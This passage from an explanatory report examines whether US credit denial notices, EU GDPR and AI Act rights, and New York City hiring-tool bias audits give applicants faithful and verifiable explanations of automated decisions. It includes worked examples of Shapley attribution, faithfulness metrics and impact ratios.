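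A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit bureau. If they used a credit score, they must also list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. That list does not satisfy ECOA, because the factors behind a bureau's score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing. The overlap can confuse applicants. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), someone refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

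### Evidence that a score predicts repayment

Regulation B requires statistical proof only when a scoring system uses the applicant's age. In testimony on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve (2010) explained that lenders may never score race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but may score age as a predictor in an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the developer must build such a system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

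The definition matters only for the use of an applicant's age, according to the trade site BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, so it does not create a general duty of validity. A system that ignores age can lawfully fail the test, and the regulation then treats it as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's discretion. A lender can therefore avoid the requirement by removing age from its system. This part of the regulation does not require a lender to prove that other factors, such as the age of a car, predict creditworthiness.

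Bank supervisors have set the wider expectation that banks' models be valid. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, joint guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

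Under the new guidance, validation includes assessing a model's *conceptual soundness*, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. For complex models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining its underlying theory. Validation also includes *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The bank keeps monitoring the model in case products, customers or markets change. It also arranges for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner under closer controls. According to the guidance, even a sound model that produces accurate outputs can be risky if the bank misuses it.

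If a bank follows all this, it will have far better evidence for a factor than an applicant could ever demand. But the guidance has several limits:

- It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this more cautiously, with non-compliance "alone" bringing no criticism. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models.
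- The agencies expect it to matter mostly to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), the 2011 text stated no such threshold.
- It excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that these models are changing too quickly to cover, and promises a request for information on how banks use them. The same bulletin rescinds the OCC's examination guidance on credit scoring models, which dated from 1997.
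- It addresses banks, while many lenders are not banks.

The guidance also has a different purpose from the notice. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. A bank loses some business when a factor leads it to reject good customers, but it rarely finds out. The guidance doesn't mention adverse action notices, and a bank could validate its default forecasts thoroughly without ever testing the method it uses to pick the reasons in those notices.

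In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised an OCC framework on AI. The group argued that the framework ignored the risks to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### The CFPB's circulars and the rule of 2026

Lenders began to use machine-learning models that their own staff could not fully understand, which raised the question of whether they still had to give accurate reasons for denying credit. The CFPB answered in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they did, and that a lender cannot meet this duty if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a denial.

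A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that give inexact reasons. Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and the circular warned lenders against simply ticking the closest one. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice may have to name the type of shop or goods. The Federal Trade Commission sued a card company, CompuCredit, over a similar practice in 2008, alleging that it had limited customers' credit lines because of spending at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

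"Insufficient projected income" is a lender's interpretation of the applicant's profession, much like the employer's "diligence". The CFPB wanted lenders to report the profession itself, which lets applicants see that the lender judged them by their job. But the lender still does not have to show that people in that job repay less reliably.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, and withdrew the 2023 circular the same year. Circulars were policy statements to enforcement agencies on how the CFPB read the law, and they imposed no requirements. The statute and the official interpretation remain, including the comment that ticking the closest available box is not enough. However, lenders and applicants lost the CFPB's application of those words to algorithms. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is accurate enough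 for a model that scored a profession. The older reading still seems to fit the text better, since the factor "actually considered or scored" was the profession.

The CFPB made a larger change in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, the rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and eliminates the "effects test". None of these amendments changes the denial notice.

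Under the effects test, or disparate impact test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group more than others, unless it showed that the practice met a legitimate business need. This defence was one of the few times a lender might have to produce evidence for a factor. Removing the test from Regulation B therefore gives lenders less reason to show that their factors are valid, though they must still disclose faithfully which factors they used. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. A notice that cites "rental history" may be faithful, but the applicant will not learn from it that the factor works as a proxy for race.

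The National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued to challenge the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### A menu without the right reasons

Massachusetts also provides a detailed example of how false reasons can get into notices. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, which mainly makes and refinances private student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the state's attorney general. Earnest denied the allegations, so the account below is the state's version, taken from the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

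When Earnest's employees turned down an applicant by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models gave weight to educational variables such as the rank of the applicant's school, but versions of the menu left some of these out. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later introduced a second model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee who could not see inside the first model had to work out why that model had declined the application.

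None of this requires an intent to deceive. An applicant who had attended a mediocre school and had a good income might have read a plausible reason, checked the relevant records, and found nothing to correct. Finding the fault took an investigator with access to the company's systems and records.

The settlement applies only to Earnest, but it requires more than Regulation B does. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for its credit decisions, and it must be able to confirm the accuracy of "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". It must also keep the model's inputs and predictions for each application, document its automated decisions for four years, and report to the attorney general annually after an initial review.

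The state also objected to the factors themselves. It said that the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default on their loans, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also said that staff had selected variables for the refinancing model at their discretion, with no firm procedure for deciding whether each would predict default, and that Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce the earlier one's decisions. The complaint about how the models were built concerns validity directly, but the state brought it under its general consumer protection law, as a failure to guard against discrimination. Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank. The terms do not require it to reopen past refusals. The state can distribute the money to consumers or keep it for other purposes.

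### How Shapley attribution chooses the reasons

Earnest's menu was crude, and a lender with a machine-learning model can use a more principled method. Picking the reasons is simple with an ordinary points table. Regulation B doesn't require a particular method but gives two examples. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

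Even these two methods can rank the reasons for a denial differently. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. Applicants who just passed average 35 and 40, so the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and credit history ranks first. All applicants average 28 and 42, so the shortfalls are 8 and 12, and income ranks first. A lender that gives one reason could name either and comply.

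Machine-learning models add a harder problem, because a factor may have no points of its own. Its effect can depend on the other factors. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a solution based on *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players, and the bank applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, which is a form of feature attribution. It works like this:

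1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile, meaning the values of an applicant whom the lender would approve.
3. Start from the reference and switch its factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the score.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the rises for each factor.
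5. Name the factors with the highest averages in the notice.

Write $s(A)$ for the score when the factors in the set $A$ have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's. With $m$ factors there are $m!$ orders. The contribution of factor $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[s(P_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}) - s(P_{\pi,j})\bigr],$$

where $P_{\pi,j}$ is the set of factors that come before $j$ in the order $\pi$. The score here is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher score is worse. The contributions always add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference. In a points table the order makes no difference, and each contribution is simply the gap in points, as in the regulation's own examples.

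Shanklin and colleagues show how factors can interact. In their example, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that they have used much of their available credit. Together these raise the log-odds by 4, but either alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors, for a total of 9.5.

There are 24 possible orders. In half of them history switches before utilisation, so history adds 0 and utilisation adds 4. In the other half it is the other way round. Each therefore averages 2:

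$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \phi_{\text{utilisation}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 2.$$

Late payments keep their 3 and inquiries their 2.5, and a notice with two reasons names those two.

But correcting the utilisation entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above −2, a default probability of about 12 per cent, and this applicant scores 1.5. If the credit bureau has misreported the utilisation, correcting it would lower the score to −2.5 and the applicant would get the loan. Correcting the late payments alone would lower it only to −1.5, and the lender would still refuse. Because the notice does not list utilisation, it gives the applicant no reason to check that entry.

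Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if *either* history or utilisation is bad, and this applicant has both problems. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero and neither appears in the notice, although together they account for a large part of the refusal. The Shapley method would again give them 2 each.

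The reasons given for a denial can also depend on the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each variable, though the method allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice is meant to explain why the applicant did not qualify. Six years of credit history may look short compared with fifteen, but ordinary compared with the history of someone who only just got a loan.

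### Three tests of a faithful notice

A regulator would need a test of faithfulness to check such notices. Researchers have proposed several, and three of the best known check different properties. Let $s(x)$ be the score of the actual application.

*Infidelity* tests the numbers that an attribution gives to the factors. The tester alters the input, uses the attribution to predict how the score will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. For an attribution $\phi$ and an alteration $I$ drawn at random,

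$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x-I)])^2\bigr].$$

Lower is better.

*Sufficiency* tests a set of named reasons $R$. The tester keeps those factors and removes the rest, giving an input $x^{R}$, and sees how much of the score survives:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Lower is again better, since a small drop means that the named reasons alone nearly account for the output.

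*Comprehensiveness* does the opposite. The tester removes the named factors and keeps the rest, giving $x^{\setminus R}$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here higher is better, because the output should depend on the reasons given.

These conflict even in the loan example. Here, "removing" a factor means giving it the reference value, and infidelity is measured by altering one factor at a time. Three attributions, each listed in the order history, utilisation, late payments and inquiries, lead to three different notices.

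| Attribution | Two reasons named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Late payments, inquiries | 2 | **4** | 5.5 |
| Effect of correcting each alone: 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilisation | **0** | 5.5 | 4 |
| Whole joint effect given to utilisation: 0, 4, 3, 2.5 | Utilisation, late payments | 4 | 6.5 | **7** |

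Each attribution performs best on one test. Late payments and inquiries rank first on sufficiency because those two alone raise the score by 5.5. Utilisation and late payments rank first on comprehensiveness because correcting both would remove 7 of the 9.5. History and utilisation have the most accurate individual numbers, but naming both is redundant because once the applicant has corrected the first, correcting the second gains nothing.

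Shanklin and colleagues use an artificial model with four features to prove that the ranking of attributions can reverse from one test to another. One attribution has a perfect infidelity of 0 but ranks last of three on both of the other tests. The example does not show how often such reversals occur in real lending. In 2023, the research organisation FinRegLab tested explanation tools for lenders with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, using yet another set of criteria.

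Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness still has a shared meaning, because every test requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour. The tests are based on different interpretations of the explanation. "Late payments" might mean that late payments were enough for a refusal, or that the lender would have approved the loan without them. Until someone decides which meaning is intended, there is no fact about whether the notice is accurate. More precise measurement would not settle this, so the choice has to depend on what the notice is for.

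The law's purposes give some guidance on which measure to use. Infidelity fits poorly because it evaluates numbers, and a notice contains none. If the aim is to help people correct errors and improve their prospects, comprehensiveness seems the closest match, since it measures whether the refusal depends on the factors the applicant will check. For detecting discrimination, whether the notice can omit a contributing factor may matter more than which changes would help the applicant. The official interpretation forbids omitting a principal reason but doesn't define the term for factors that affect the decision only in combination. It accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, both of which assume that each factor has its own points.

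This leaves lenders with considerable freedom. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal and technical critics who worry that companies can exploit the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations to pick ones that are hard to contest. A lender could try several explanation methods and keep the one whose reasons attract the fewest complaints, without writing anything false. A regulator could detect this by asking which method the lender used, why it chose that method, and how often the alternatives would have produced different reasons.

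Colorado will try a different remedy from 1 January 2027, when banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant with the misreported utilisation could then find the error even though the notice had not named it. But they would have to spot it unaided, perhaps among hundreds of entries, and the data alone would not show how the model combined those entries into a refusal, which applicants in the European Union have a right to learn.

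## Explanations of credit scores in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most uses of personal data in the European Union, gives people rights over decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An applicant refused credit in this way can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which lets them ask how the company used their data to reach the decision. They can usually also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

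The GDPR does not specify how the person could check whether that information is true. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a dispute over a phone contract.

### A refusal over 10 euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, which had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

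The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing new. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough.

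CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The company seemed to have explained a different assessment from the one the operator used. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information was contrary to the facts, and the Court of Justice left it to that court to establish what had happened.

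The mismatch was visible only because it was so large. If the company had sent CK a mediocre score with the same sentence about equal weighting, the score would have been consistent with the refusal and she would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Checking a formula against other customers

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

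- the personal data that the company had processed, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the limits of an age band.

The expert also wanted the company to supply scores that it had calculated for other people under the same rule, from the six months before CK's score and the six months after it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of four factors,

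$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4,$$

where the weights add up to one. A customer has the values 20, 60, 40 and 80. With equal weights she scores 50. But she would also score 50 if the company put half the weight on the first factor, half on the last and none on the other two. Her own record therefore fits the true account and the false one equally well. A second customer, with the values 60, 40, 30 and 30, scores 40 under equal weights and 45 under the other rule, so his record exposes the false account. With a formula this simple, three suitably different customers are enough to determine all four weights. A real scoring rule has bands and other complications and needs more.

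However, these records belong to other people, who have their own data protection rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the opinion that preceded the judgment, Richard de la Tour (2024) writes that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred several questions to the Court of Justice. The central one was whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that the automated decision was actually based on it. The Vienna court argued that the right to such information would otherwise be useless, because any company could send incorrect information. It also asked whether, when checking an explanation requires other people's data or a trade secret, the company could give these only to an authority or a court, which would then check the explanation independently. The Vienna court recognized that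 the person concerned would then never see the details and might be unable to contest them.

### The answer from Luxembourg

The Court of Justice first paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which concerned scores from a German credit agency. In December 2023, it held in *SCHUFA* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The company that calculates the score therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain just because another business sent the refusal.

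Richard de la Tour delivered his opinion in September 2024. He was the case's advocate general, an adviser whose view does not bind the judges. He proposed two requirements for the information:

1. It must describe the method and criteria in concise, plain language, including how the company weighted the criteria.
2. It must be complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate, and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

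Richard de la Tour also concluded that the company need not disclose its algorithm, since few people could understand it. These positions are hard to reconcile because the expert had reported that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the values that went into it. A plain-language summary may be easier to read, but CK cannot recalculate her score from it. Richard de la Tour acknowledged that what a company discloses may sometimes be insufficient for verification, and he relied on authorities and courts to handle those cases.

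On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must explain its system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

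The words "actually applied" make this a faithfulness requirement. The judges also applied it to the mismatch. If CK had never received the profile that the operator saw, she could demand it as her own personal data. If the company had calculated two different results, it had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the one that was used.

However, the judges did not adopt Richard de la Tour's second requirement. They answered the Vienna court's question about verification together with two others, and they said what the company must explain without saying that the recipient must be able to verify it. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but she may have to trust that it is true unless an authority or a court investigates further.

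An American lender must name the factors it actually scored but need not say how they counted against the applicant. The European right is wider because it also covers how the company used the data. But CK waited more than five years after the final ruling in her favour for the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### Trade secrets

Companies that calculate credit scores have plausible reasons to keep their formulas secret, since competitors could copy a published formula and applicants could learn to game it. Austria's Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets. An Austrian statute also generally denied people access to their own data when access would compromise a business secret.

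The Court of Justice rejected that rule because a member state cannot settle the conflict in advance for every case. If a company believes that the information contains a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the "allegedly protected information" to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

A company can therefore no longer end the matter by asserting that something is secret, because someone outside the company reads the material and can reject the claim. Unlike CK, that reader could also put her data into the formula, check whether it produces the score in the refusal, and repeat the test for other customers. Data protection authorities have the power to demand all the information they need for their tasks.

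The judgment requires the authority or court to decide how much the applicant may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court must verify that the company's explanation is accurate, but the answer does not mention verification. An authority with few technical staff could read the formula, find that it is a genuine secret, and approve a short summary for the applicant without ever running a case through the formula. Whether the European right works as a test of faithfulness depends largely on what authorities and national courts do with the files they receive.

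### Choosing among true explanations

Even an authority that checks every statement would face a problem that Bordt, Finck and colleagues described in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They distinguish situations by the interests of the people involved. An engineer looking for faults in her own model has good reason to seek the most revealing explanation. A company that has refused a customer is in an adversarial position, because the customer wants grounds to contest the decision and the company wants it to stand.

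They argue that the company controls the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. For a complex model, different methods and settings yield different explanations of the same decision, and no agreed standard identifies the true one. The company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and no one can show that explanation to be false. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot provide the transparency they are legally meant to provide in such cases, and that lawmakers should say more clearly what explanation duties are for, since other means may serve those aims better.

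Unlike in the example of the four weights, where a second customer exposed one account as false, the ambiguity here remains even if everyone can see the rule. Suppose a model refuses anyone who scores below 60, and a woman scores 50. Being ten years older, living in a different district, or having spent two more years with her phone company would each have been enough for her to pass. The company using the model tells her only about the third. This explanation is correct and even useful, but she does not suspect that living in a different district would, by itself, have changed the result.

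The judgment slightly limits this kind of selection. The woman must be able to understand which of her data the company used, so her district should appear somewhere in the explanation. But the judges also suggested that it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, and they did not say who chooses which differences to report.

One possible reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a company has much less power if it can only choose among true statements than if it can invent false ones. An authority can test a claim about the model, such as "Two more years would have been enough", in seconds. A company limited to such claims cannot blame a factor that played no part.

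The law could also take the choice of explanation away from the company. Explanation methods disagree largely because they answer different questions, as with the American credit notices, so a regulator could prescribe the question, the method and the reference profile. The company could then no longer choose among explanations after seeing the results. It would still design the model, though, and might favour one whose prescribed explanations look harmless.

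A third reply is that the argument concerns post-hoc explanations of complex models, and many credit scores are not that complex. The Vienna expert expected a formula to reproduce CK's score. If such a formula exists, CK needed the company to disclose the rule it had used and the profile it had sent, and her trouble had little to do with ambiguity.

Inspection by an authority does not fully answer the objection, and partly supports it. An authority that has the model can change the district in a thousand records and count how many refusals become acceptances. It learns more from this test than from any explanation the company could write. The explanation still matters to the applicant, who has to decide whether to complain. The objection is most serious for her because she has only the company's letter.

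### Whether the score predicts default

If the company complied in full and gave CK a complete and true explanation, she would know, for instance, that her date of birth and address lowered her score, and by how much. Like the recipient of an American notice, she would still not know whether those factors predict anything, such as whether people of her age at such addresses fail to pay their phone bills more often than others. The judgment gives her no right to that information.

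The expert's comparison cases would not help either. They list scores, and a test of prediction also needs to know who later paid. Even with payment records, 25 people would be far too few. If a score implies a probability of default $p$, the number of people needed to check it to within a margin $m$, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Checking a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of default to within 2 percentage points requires payment records for about 860 people who all received that forecast. With 25 people the margin is about 12 points, so the forecast would be compatible with no defaults or with one person in five defaulting. Applicants whom companies refused have no payments to record. Only the company, or an authority that can demand its data, could carry out this test.

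The GDPR's separate accuracy principle, in Article 5, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". This clearly covers the inputs to a credit score, so if the company has CK's old address, she can have it corrected. The Court of Justice noted that the general right of access exists partly so that people can check that the data about them are correct.

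It is less clear whether the accuracy principle also covers the quality of the forecast, though there is a reasonable argument that it does. The score is also personal data, the company processes it to predict payment, and a score that does not predict payment is inaccurate for that purpose. Article 5 also makes the company responsible for demonstrating compliance, which would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence.

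The argument against applying correction and erasure to credit scores is that these remedies are meant for records. A wrong address can be replaced with the right one, but if CK challenged a forecast that she had a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, nobody could say what the correct figure was. Even if she paid every bill, that would not make the forecast wrong. The scoring method can be wrong, and may be wrong for thousands of people at once, but a right that each person exercises over their own file is a poor way to find that out.

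The GDPR does address the scoring method in Recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, which calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" in profiling and for measures that minimise the risk of errors. Richard de la Tour cited the recital in arguing that the explanation must be accurate. It could equally support a duty to use valid scores. But a recital helps courts interpret the binding articles and does not create a duty on its own, and Recital 71 sets no minimum level of performance for a score.

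### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring that evidence. It imposes duties on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, and on *deployers*, who use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III. *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, notes that credit scoring is one of these uses.

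Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. Article 15 requires the system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. Article 86, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

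Article 15 is the only one of the three that a useless score would breach even if its owner explained it perfectly. An accuracy rule suits predictions of default because companies record whether customers pay and can compare each forecast with what happened. Accuracy on bank loans may still be a poor guide to accuracy on phone contracts at 10 euros a month, so the accuracy figure has to come from the use in question.

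The duty still has gaps. It requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 13, providers must give the accuracy figures to the deployer, such as a lender, but Article 86 gives a refused applicant no right to them. Providers of credit scores will also mostly assess their own compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently require an outside assessment body.

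That amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the part of the Act that includes Articles 13 and 15.

| Provision | Who benefits directly | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | The person scored | Already applies |
| Article 13, information | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, accuracy | Anyone affected by the score | 2 December 2027 |
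| Article 86, explanation | The person affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but disputable |

The Union attributed the delay to a lack of technical standards and national authorities. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. So credit scoring companies do not yet have a harmonised standard for determining what level of accuracy is appropriate.

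It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), published by the privacy think tank FPF, shows that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still holds for provisions without their own date. Article 86 has no date of its own, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk has been postponed until December 2027. One can argue that a right already exists against the deployers of these systems, or that no system legally falls into the category until then.

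The second reading seems stronger, at least for systems already in use. The Act will apply to high-risk systems placed on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this exempts a lender from both Article 86 and the duties on accuracy if it keeps using an existing score. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after the rules start, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that finds its old score performing poorly would therefore have a reason not to redesign it thoroughly, because doing so would bring it under the new rules.

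When Article 86 does apply, it will probably matter most for decisions in which a system advises and a person decides, such as when a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan on several grounds. Article 86 applies only where Union law does not already provide the same right, and after the judgment in CK's case the GDPR provides it for fully automated decisions. Article 86 requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation but does not repeat the Court's words about the procedure "actually applied", so a court would have to decide whether the explanation must meet the same test of faithfulness.

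The amended Act also allows public bodies that enforce Union law on fundamental rights to request the documentation that companies keep under the Act, through the national authority that supervises the market. A data protection authority with a complaint like CK's could therefore ask for tests of the score's accuracy as well as the formula. But if the score entered the market before December 2027 and has not changed since, the company may never have had to produce those tests.

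## Hiring tools: published bias audits and the duty to validate

American employers have faced both disclosure and validation rules for the same hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose test screens out one group more than another is expected to show that the test is related to the job. New York has barely enforced its law, and in December 2026 the federal employment regulator voted to rescind the standards in the Guidelines.

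### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in 2023. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions, in the definition quoted by *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

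The main figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.8.$$

The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and can keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone sue under another law. The familiar 0.8 threshold comes from the *four-fifths rule* in the federal Guidelines, which generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

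Suppose a vendor sells a product that ignores the applications and picks 45 per cent of candidates by lottery. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, the ratio will come out above 0.9 more than 19 times in 20. The employer can publish an excellent audit of a tool that measures nothing. (With only 20 applicants in each group, the same lottery would fall below 0.8 about half the time, so a ratio from a small sample mostly reflects chance.)

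A useful test can also look bad in a bias audit. A court that hires Spanish interpreters has to test applicants' Spanish, and pass rates may differ widely between ethnic groups. The audit would report that difference correctly, but it would not show that the job requires Spanish.

Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An earlier draft compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because groups can differ elsewhere in the range. In this invented example, the employer interviews only the highest scorers:

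| | Applicants | Above the median | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Group B | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Ratio for group B | | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish the 1.0.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also do not specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process, or what evidence the auditor should collect. The required categories are sex and race or ethnicity, so employers need not report on age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems they met when building software for these audits.

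None of this helps an applicant find out why the tool rejected them. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the claims that automated systems make, points out that someone contesting a decision needs evidence about their own case, including what the system claimed about them and what source it relied on.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

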